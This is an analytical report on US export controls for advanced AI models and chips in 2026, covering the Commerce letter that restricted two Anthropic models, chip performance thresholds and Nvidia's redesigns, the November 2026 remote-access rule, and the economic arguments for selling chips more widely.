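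On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

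The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June a second letter allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models in a statement (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

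The letter's legality is doubtful. Writing to the department, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the letter a significant new application of export control powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if doing so reveals the technology. Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

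The department's best argument may be that a user who asks a model enough questions can copy much of its ability, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can similarly use a finished program to reconstruct something like its original code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. The department also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few named countries, though its letter covered foreigners from every country. At least one company had sued by 23 June, but the controls ended before the courts settled the question.

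A model licence takes effect much faster than a control on chips or machines. The June letter stopped people in the middle of their work. A licence can also be used to cut off customers who already have access, whereas a chip keeps working after the government stops trusting its buyer. But this depends on the developer keeping the weights on its own computers. If someone steals or publishes them, the developer can no longer cut off access to the model.

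The letter was also closer to denial than to compute governance. It restricted foreigners, including allies, but did not limit what Anthropic could train next or what Americans could legally do with the models. A separate executive order that month, which Woodward and Rogoyski also describe, set up a government review of leading models before release. This review is closer to the aim of compute governance because it applies to American laboratories.

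The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this risk with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe spent years building its own system, Galileo, even though the two were allies.

Customers who want a model that nobody can switch off already have alternatives. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone with enough chips can run. In British and American government tests, it broke through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. A licensing letter to an American company does not affect Kimi K3, but running it for thousands of users still requires a data centre full of AI chips.

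## Setting limits on chips and on computing capacity

An export rule has to specify which chips need a licence, using numbers that a seller can check. Officials worry about capabilities that no data sheet lists, such as a rival's ability to train a leading model, so they set a threshold for something measurable that tends to go with the capability. Since 2022 BIS has limited a chip's speed, the speed of its connections, its speed per square millimetre and, most recently, the total speed that a data centre can supply to Chinese companies. Within weeks of each of the first two versions of the rules, Nvidia had designed new chips that stayed within the limits.

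### The two conditions of October 2022

BIS initially controlled a chip under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. Its TPP had to be at least 4,800, which is equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions. These thresholds were just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a link of exactly 600 GB/s.

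BIS included the second condition, on connection speed, because a large model does not fit on one chip. A cluster divides the model among many chips, which constantly exchange results. A fast chip with slow connections is less useful for this, though it can still recognise images or recommend videos. By restricting only chips with both fast processing and fast connections, BIS hoped to block supercomputers without affecting ordinary uses.

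But the controls applied only to chips that met both conditions. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its link cut to 400 GB/s. The H800, which followed in March 2023, was an H100 with its link cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. It kept the H100's full TPP, which was more than three times the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | TPP per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
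| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2.9 |

The slower link turned out to be a modest handicap. It joins only the eight chips inside one server. Between servers, data travels over separate networking equipment at about 50 GB/s per chip for both the H100 and the H800, so engineers who train large models already have to design around slow connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, the engineers adjusted by sending each piece of text to at most four servers and reserving 20 of each chip's 132 cores for managing traffic. That left about 15% fewer cores for computation, but the main training run still took less than two months.

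The 2022 limit served the choke-point rationale, but it failed because BIS required a licence only when a chip's processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips were both above the limit. If either speed had been enough to require a licence, the H800 would have needed one, but so would many chips with fast links and slow processors, which BIS had wanted to leave unrestricted.

### Speed per square millimetre

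In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself, which caught the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts made with advanced transistors, roughly the 16 nm generation or newer. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and together they could do much the same work. But each would still have a density of 6.0, so the 2023 rule would cover them, because it applies to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

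BIS also created a lower group, for which an exporter had to notify it before shipping to China and wait for an answer. A data-centre chip falls into this group in either of two cases:

- Its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92.
- Its TPP is at least 1,600, and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

By November 2023 Nvidia had three new chips for China, each designed to fall just under one of the rule's thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 (the threshold is 2,400) and a density of 2.9. The L20 has a density of 3.1 (the threshold is 3.2). The smallest, the L2, has a density of 5.2 but a TPP of 1,544 (the threshold is 1,600).

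A company can lower its chip's performance density by wasting silicon. Nvidia's H20 uses an expensive piece of silicon as large as the H100's, but it is about 85% slower at 16-bit calculations. This is a partial success for a government that wants to make a rival's computing more expensive.

The 2023 limits also applied to products that had little to do with the policy. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more requires a licence for export to China even if it was never meant for a data centre. This included Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia replaced it in China with a version at about 4,700.

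In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to fit beneath a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia designed the H20 to fit beneath the limits, but her department never restricted it. The Trump administration did so in April 2025, about 17 months after Nvidia designed the chip, and reversed the decision that summer.

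A published limit lets companies plan, because they can work out before designing a chip whether it will need a licence and how much they can still sell. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around but would leave honest exporters unsure whether they need a licence. As a partial alternative, BIS can already impose a licence requirement on a particular company's product by letter.

The TPP threshold of 4,800 has not changed since 2022, although Nvidia's B200 reaches about 36,000. Under the old policy of keeping China a fixed distance behind, BIS would have raised the threshold as technology improved. Leaving it in place fits the newer aim of keeping the largest possible lead. But Huawei's Ascend 910B has a TPP of roughly 5,100, so the threshold now restricts American chips slower than one China can make. Khan's condition for a sensible control would rule this out. Since January 2026, BIS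 has softened the control by considering licences case by case for chips well above the threshold.

### Why the H20 was good at inference

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, so it can read a model's weights sooner for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. For a single user, the reading takes

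- on an H20: 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 thousandths of a second
- on an H100: 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 20.9 thousandths of a second

The calculation for each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion. The H20, at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, finishes it in about half a millisecond and then waits for memory. Because memory limits the speed, the H20 can write about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48, even though the H100's processor is nearly seven times as fast.

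The result changes when a service is busy, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for many users' next tokens. The reading time stays the same, while the calculation time grows with each user. The two are equal at about 37 users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. Above 300 users, the H100 can in theory produce nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must also reread a stored record of each user's text, and users cannot share those records. The H20 is slow at first processing a long prompt, because that work is mostly calculation.

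These are upper bounds that ignore software and networking delays, but they explain why Chinese companies wanted a chip with so little processing speed. TPP reflects a concern about training, which keeps the processor busy, and is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. Developers also refine models by having them generate answers, so a chip that does this at low cost helps with part of training too.

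In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists among the rule's new and revised entries. The limit, 2 GB/s per square millimetre of a memory stack, covered every stack then in production, but it applied only to memory sold separately from a processor. Huawei could no longer legally buy the stacks it needed for its own chips, while Nvidia could still sell China the same kind of memory inside an H20. This makes some sense if the government fears Chinese chip production more than Chinese use of American chips, but little sense if it wants to limit how much AI China can run. The January 2026 rule for the H200 does limit the memory speed of a finished chip.

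### Counting the operations in a training run

Lawmakers who want to govern AI models, whoever develops them, have instead counted the total number of operations used to make a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

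President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because even a small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both use 10²⁶. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company that trains a large model doesn't face them.

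The tenfold difference between the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the American one of 10²⁶ determined which models each covered first. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold covered a model that people were already using. Biden's order was meant for the next generation, and no known model had reached 10²⁶ when he signed it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, and a legislature then has to decide whether it wanted to regulate only the leading developers or every developer whose models reach a certain ability.

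The European and Californian laws count the compute used for later refinement as well as for the main training run, which partly addresses the complaint that thresholds ignore reinforcement learning. Neither law counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

An exporter cannot apply such a threshold because nobody knows, when Nvidia ships a chip, how many operations it will contribute to which model. Even afterwards, the regulator mostly has to rely on the developer's own figure. BIS tried to bring the threshold into export law with the AI Diffusion Rule, whose controls on model weights began at 10²⁶ operations. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed those controls.

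Biden's order also set a reporting threshold that a data centre's operator could check. Owners had to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. Like TPP, this threshold applies to the rate of computing, while the training thresholds apply to the total number of operations. The total is the rate multiplied by the running time, so a small cluster can pass any training threshold if it runs long enough.

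### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All the chip limits left remote access uncovered, and changing their thresholds could not close this gap. A company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy H100s without a licence and rent all of them to a Chinese developer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules. BIS repeated this in 2014.

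The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves the 2009 opinion partly standing. It does not control the renting of compute as such. Instead, it requires a licence to deliver AI chips to a data centre if the seller knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in certain countries, or whose ultimate parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needed a licence to receive the chips. (The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.)

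The countries are those under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but China is the only one with large AI developers. Whether the restrictions apply depends on where a data centre's customer has its headquarters, and the data centre itself can be anywhere outside the United States.

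"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because it also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The control also covers foreign-made servers that contain controlled chips, however small the share of American content, although export law often ignores small amounts of such content in foreign goods.

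The rule covers chips classified under 3A090 and computers containing them. Chips designed to stay outside 3A090, such as the H20, therefore seem not to need this licence, even in large numbers.

BIS will judge applications case by case, whereas it still presumes denial for sales of the most powerful chips to China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a licence to rent a B200 in Johor than to buy one for Shanghai. A government might prefer the company to rent, because it can more easily inspect a data centre outside China and can cut off its supply of further chips. But case-by-case review also makes the rule's effect depend on how many licences BIS grants, which BIS had not made clear by early December.

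Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a customer, are exempt. BIS considers them less dangerous than language models. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and needs a lot of compute to recommend videos. It is also difficult for data centre operators to check that customers stay within the exemption, because the same chips could train a language model at night and an operator may see only how busy they are.

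### Five more countries

The second part of the rule concerns where the chips go. Sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, passed on Nvidia chips. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

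Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need this licence as long as BIS receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Microsoft still needs a licence if the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

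BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

Suppliers and banks reacted quickly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia had asked its server manufacturers to stop shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this business may return once companies know what BIS will license.

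### Limits that a chip factory can check

The third part deals with a weakness in every limit based on TPP. The foundry that makes a chip often doesn't know its TPP, because the designer writes the specifications and may lie.

Since January 2025, BIS has therefore required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090 unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. One such reason is that BIS or an allied government has vetted the designer. Another is that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. A factory can estimate the transistor count from the chip's area and the manufacturing process, without trusting the customer. The count is a rough guide to speed, and a harmless phone or computer processor can exceed the 30 billion threshold.

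The November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers that BIS has not approved and that are based in countries where AI chips need a licence, which now include the five added countries. A foundry may therefore have to treat a car processor designed by a start-up in Singapore as an AI chip.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. Together they would draw roughly half a megawatt, which is too little for anyone to notice from outside. About four of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, each holding 72 chips, would also reach the limit.

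TPP includes the bit length, so dividing by 16 gives the rate for 16-bit operations:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Suppose a Chinese developer rents all of this for 90 days and keeps the chips at 40% of their peak speed, a typical figure for training. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would reach

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

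At the same rate, larger amounts of training would take this long:

| Amount of training | Operations | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| GPT-4 (2023), Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Threshold in California, New York and Biden's order | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

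Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could roughly halve these times, but training a leading model would still be out of reach. If the compute used for leading models has kept doubling every six months since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a training run at the end of 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than a thousand times what the limit allows in 90 days. BIS says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and the limit is strict for training a new leading model in one place.

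The limit leaves plenty of room for other work, such as refining an existing model. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that startled American investors in January 2025, was V3 with further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later reported that this step took less than two weeks on 512 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million, well under the limit. Without anyone needing a licence, a developer could train a base model in China on Huawei's chips and any Nvidia chips it already owns, then refine it on rented chips in Japan, which isn't one of the five added countries.

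Inference is an intermediate case. DeepSeek disclosed that over one day in early 2025 its whole public service used an average of about 1,800 H800s and generated 168 billion tokens. A data centre at the limit could have handled around 40% of that load. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them abroad. If they do, they would have to spread a popular service over several unlinked data centres to stay under the limit. This is easy for inference because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate.

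Compute structuring, or splitting a training run to stay below a limit, is harder but possible. Ten unlinked data centres, each just below the limit, could together perform 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than twice the EU threshold. If the customer connected the sites itself, the sites might well count as linked, but an operator that saw only its own tenth of the work would have no reason to suspect this. The rule partly addresses the problem by making operators investigate who owns their customers.

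A lower limit would make splitting more laborious, but it would also require ordinary companies that rent a few dozen chips to get licences. A higher limit would barely restrict refinement and inference. The right level depends on which uses BIS most wants to prevent, and its stated aim covers "training or running" advanced models. For training alone, a leading run would still have taken decades under a limit several times higher.

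The rule uses the methods of compute governance, since data centre operators must identify their large customers and BIS receives monthly reports on where American companies' chips have gone, but its purpose is denial. The rule doesn't apply when a laboratory in California or London rents a hundred thousand chips for a dangerous model, but a supplier would need a licence to rent a thousand to a Chinese hospital group for reading X-rays. The exemption for American companies in the five countries comes from the market-access rationale, because it keeps those markets open to American cloud providers.

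### Deadlines and disputed points

Goods already in transit on 19 November can complete the journey under a 30-day grace period, which AIAIAI.FYI says ends on 21 December 2026. Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions".

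That wording is unusual, because a company that breaks an export rule normally faces fines or prosecution. But a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and keeps serving the same customer is not exporting anything, so BIS may have doubted that it could punish the operator directly. BIS can still threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, though this threat is much less effective against an operator that does not want to expand.

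BIS has a stronger legal basis when a data centre takes on a new Chinese customer. The regulations count a change in an item's use or user as a transfer within a country, even if the item does not move. Morrison Foerster notes that the control then applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export. The firm also says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. If those assertions are correct, some operators may have broken the law while relying on what BIS told the industry in 2009 and 2014.

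The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access directly. Supporters of the bill can point out that BIS had to regulate deliveries to influence rentals. Nanos and colleagues also describe a gap in the current rules. Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, and export rules do not cover this because no chip leaves the country. The bill might close that gap.

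The meaning of "knowledge" will also cause problems. In export law it includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. But AI chips work for years, and a manufacturer in Taiwan can hardly predict whom a Brazilian cloud company will serve in 2029.

There is a dispute about who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This matters in practice because BIS's licensing officers must now interpret limits that other officials chose.

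China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which Johnson notes is often reserved for emergencies. Companies can object until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to concentrate on the 12,000,000 limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS will then have four weeks to change either before existing data centres need their licences.

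## The case for selling chips more widely

All of these limits cost American companies sales. Supporters of market access believe that the lost sales hurt the United States more than they hurt China. They have five main arguments:

- Sales abroad pay for the research behind the next generation of chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, argues this, as does the think tank ITIF.
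- Programmers who write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, tend to stay with it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, therefore wants Chinese developers to keep working on Nvidia's chips.
- Every chip that Nvidia sells in China takes money and experience away from Huawei. Huang makes this argument too.
- Countries that cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, often warned of this.
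- Countries that depend on American chips will give Washington leverage later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said so most bluntly.

Most of these advocates stand to gain from wider sales. Huang owns about 3% of Nvidia. The SIA's members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and technology companies help fund ITIF. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. Lutnick negotiates trade deals and can offer permission to buy chips as part of them. Economists without a stake in the industry have mostly studied the narrower question of how much the controls cost American companies.

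### Huang's three principles

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, given to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang (2026) set out three principles for American leadership in AI. First, he said, the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. Second, the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Third, open models, whose weights anyone can download, are important to America's freedom to innovate. He added that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

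He had been more combative in 2025, when he called US policy's assumption that China could not make AI chips "clearly wrong", according to Fierce Sensors. He also said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only made them stronger abroad. His 2026 statement didn't repeat this or ask for permission to sell any particular chip to China. The circumstances were awkward, since the senators had called him to answer questions about smuggling. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board had reinstated him only ten days earlier, less than two weeks after he resigned.

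The second principle limits exports only loosely. The United States could have the newest chips first and the most chips overall even if China had nearly as many. Jake Sullivan's 2022 aim of the largest possible lead would rule out such a small gap.

The third principle suits Nvidia's business, because anyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it. Nvidia (2026) told shareholders in August that open models promote the use of its products worldwide, but that demand could fall if people ran these models mainly on competitors' chips. By November it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

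At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. She said Huang and his friends in the administration stood to make a lot of money from selling to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Sales and the research budget

Designing a leading chip costs billions of dollars up front, whether the company goes on to sell one million chips or two million, so a company with more customers can afford more research. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a possible "death spiral", in which a company that loses sales cuts its research, falls behind and loses more sales. China bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors in 2022, and American companies had 53.4% of that market. Their sales in China were therefore about a sixth of global chip sales, though most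 were of ordinary chips that the controls do not cover.

Nvidia is the company most affected by the limits on AI chips. The first three rows below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* and the last from its August 2026 report. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Fiscal year | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
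| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| 2027, first half | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

These figures are based on where the direct customer has its headquarters, and that customer may be a manufacturer building servers for another company. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based in China spent $7.9 billion, but Nvidia's shipments to China of Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200, were worth less than $0.9 billion. Most of the $7.9 billion must have come from other products or from equipment for use outside China.

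China's share fell by almost two-thirds while Nvidia's total revenue grew. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% in a year. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre processors in China. In the first half of fiscal 2027 it spent $13.4 billion on research and development, up 62%, and about three times as much on share buybacks.

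A rough estimate shows how much research the Chinese market might pay for. In August 2025 Huang valued that market at $50 billion for the year if Nvidia could offer competitive products, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia now spends about 7.5% of its revenue on research, so if it spent the same share of the extra money:

$50 billion × 0.075 ≈ $3.8 billion a year

That is a lot of research funding, but Nvidia spent more than ten times as much on share buybacks in six months of 2026, so lost sales in China are not what limits its research budget.

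Smaller suppliers are more vulnerable. The best evidence comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines what happened to American companies when the US government put one of their Chinese customers on an export blacklist. Its stock-market sample has 156 suppliers and 250 such events between 2010 and 2022. For each event, it compares the supplier's share price with what its usual relationship to the market would predict, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after.

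Affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than predicted, costing them an average of $857 million each in market value and $130 billion in total. Annual accounts show that their revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar-sized companies in the same industry that exported to China. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any blacklist, and over the next three years they found no replacements in the United States or in allied countries.

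The study measures the effects of blacklisting particular customers, many of them in telecommunications and transport, and almost all of the period it covers came before the chip limits of October 2022. CEPA, a think tank, misreads the study when it cites the $130 billion as the cost of "the new controls" on chips. The suppliers' trouble finding new customers also doesn't apply to Nvidia, which has more orders than it can fill.

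The death spiral does not appear in the data. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the affected companies' capital spending, which CSIS takes as a sign that the companies had kept their long-term investment plans. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment, so it is only indirect evidence about research. CSIS also cites figures from another think tank, Silverado Policy Accelerator, showing that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China slipped from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion.

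Higher estimates of the damage assume much broader restrictions. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American chip companies lost the whole Chinese market, and it acknowledges that the actual controls are limited. Its results are a good argument against extending the controls to ordinary chips, but they don't reliably measure what the limits on AI chips cost.

A large cost also doesn't prove that a control is a mistake. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a dominant country benefits from export controls even though they destroy some of its companies' value. They suggest that the government could reduce the companies' losses by stimulating domestic demand for the restricted products.

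### When every chip already has a buyer

The research argument depends on sales to China adding to Nvidia's total sales. In August 2026 Nvidia said its supply was constrained. It had promised its suppliers $279 billion for parts and future capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier, and by October the figure was $390 billion. When supply from TSMC and the memory makers limits how many chips Nvidia can sell, a chip sold to China is one that a customer elsewhere doesn't get, so the sale adds little to Nvidia's revenue or research budget.

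Whether selling chips to China displaces sales to American buyers depends on timing. If the chips are already in a warehouse and few other customers want them, selling them to China takes little from American buyers. A new order, however, competes with American orders for factory capacity and memory. Over several years, extra demand can lead suppliers to build more factories, so everyone eventually gets more chips. But a supplier would be rash to build a factory for Chinese orders that either government might block.

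The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its version of the defence bill in October 2025, would have required chip companies to offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Nvidia opposed the act, saying that the company never deprives American customers to serve others, and Congress left the act out of the final bill. Huang's second principle gives American buyers much the same priority, but as a general aim rather than a legal duty.

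### Why programmers stay with CUDA

Since 2007, Nvidia has offered CUDA, which programmers use to write small functions, called kernels, that the chip runs on thousands of pieces of data at once. Nvidia also supplies libraries of finely tuned kernels for common jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers or passing results between chips. Most AI developers never write a kernel because they use a free toolkit such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries for them.

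Moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips means replacing those libraries with Huawei's own, CANN. Engineers then have to rewrite their company's custom kernels and adapt the program to a different memory arrangement. If the model trains more slowly or gives different answers, they must find out why, with fewer people to ask. Every CUDA user who reports a fault or publishes code makes CUDA more useful to the next user. Farrell and Newman described the same process in payment networks.

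Huang applies this to Chinese models. In 2025, according to The Decoder, he said that "America wins" when models such as DeepSeek's run best on American infrastructure, and that export controls should not "drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals". DeepSeek gives its models away, so if its engineers tune them for Nvidia's chips, a company in Brazil that downloads one has a reason to buy those chips. Tuning the models for Huawei's Ascend chips would give Huawei that advantage instead.

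Some evidence suggests that switching is hard. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips. After repeated failures, the company went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend only for inference. But the Ascend hardware was also unstable and had slower connections between chips, so this one case can't show how much of the difficulty was due to software.

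The biggest chip buyers depend least on CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from both Google and Amazon. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can afford a team to adapt its software. Inference is easier to move to other chips than training is, because a company can adapt one finished model and then run it for months. A government that wants its companies to switch can pay for the work or order them to do it.

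Chinese developers can also stay on CUDA without new sales to China, by using the Nvidia chips they already own or renting others abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts such renting and so works against Huang's aim.

### Huawei's customers

If ByteDance buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses a customer, and even Allen accepts that Chinese designers need customers to improve. Crosignani and colleagues found that controls redirect business in this way. Blacklisted Chinese companies made up for lost American suppliers by turning to Chinese ones, and their existing suppliers in other countries earned more.

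The reply is that a memory shortage limits Huawei's output, so it can probably sell every chip it finishes. As long as that is true, an Nvidia chip sold in China adds to the country's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. Huang's argument would be much stronger if Huawei could produce more than it could sell, because the two companies would then be competing for the same orders. The argument therefore matters most if the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment fail.

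Beijing's plans are the other difficulty. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, which Allen wrote during the Biden administration, describes a strategy of buying American AI chips for now while developing Chinese ones as soon as possible. Researchers at CSET examined 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, when the state was already funding Chinese replacements, and found that every purchase of AI chips specified American products.

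Private companies were slower to follow the plan, so supporters of market access could fairly argue that Beijing's goals had little effect while American chips were easy to buy. That argument became harder to defend in November 2025, when Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres under construction to remove foreign AI chips.

### Leverage that wears out

In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should keep its best chips for itself and sell China enough of its weaker ones for "their developers [to] get addicted to the American technology stack".

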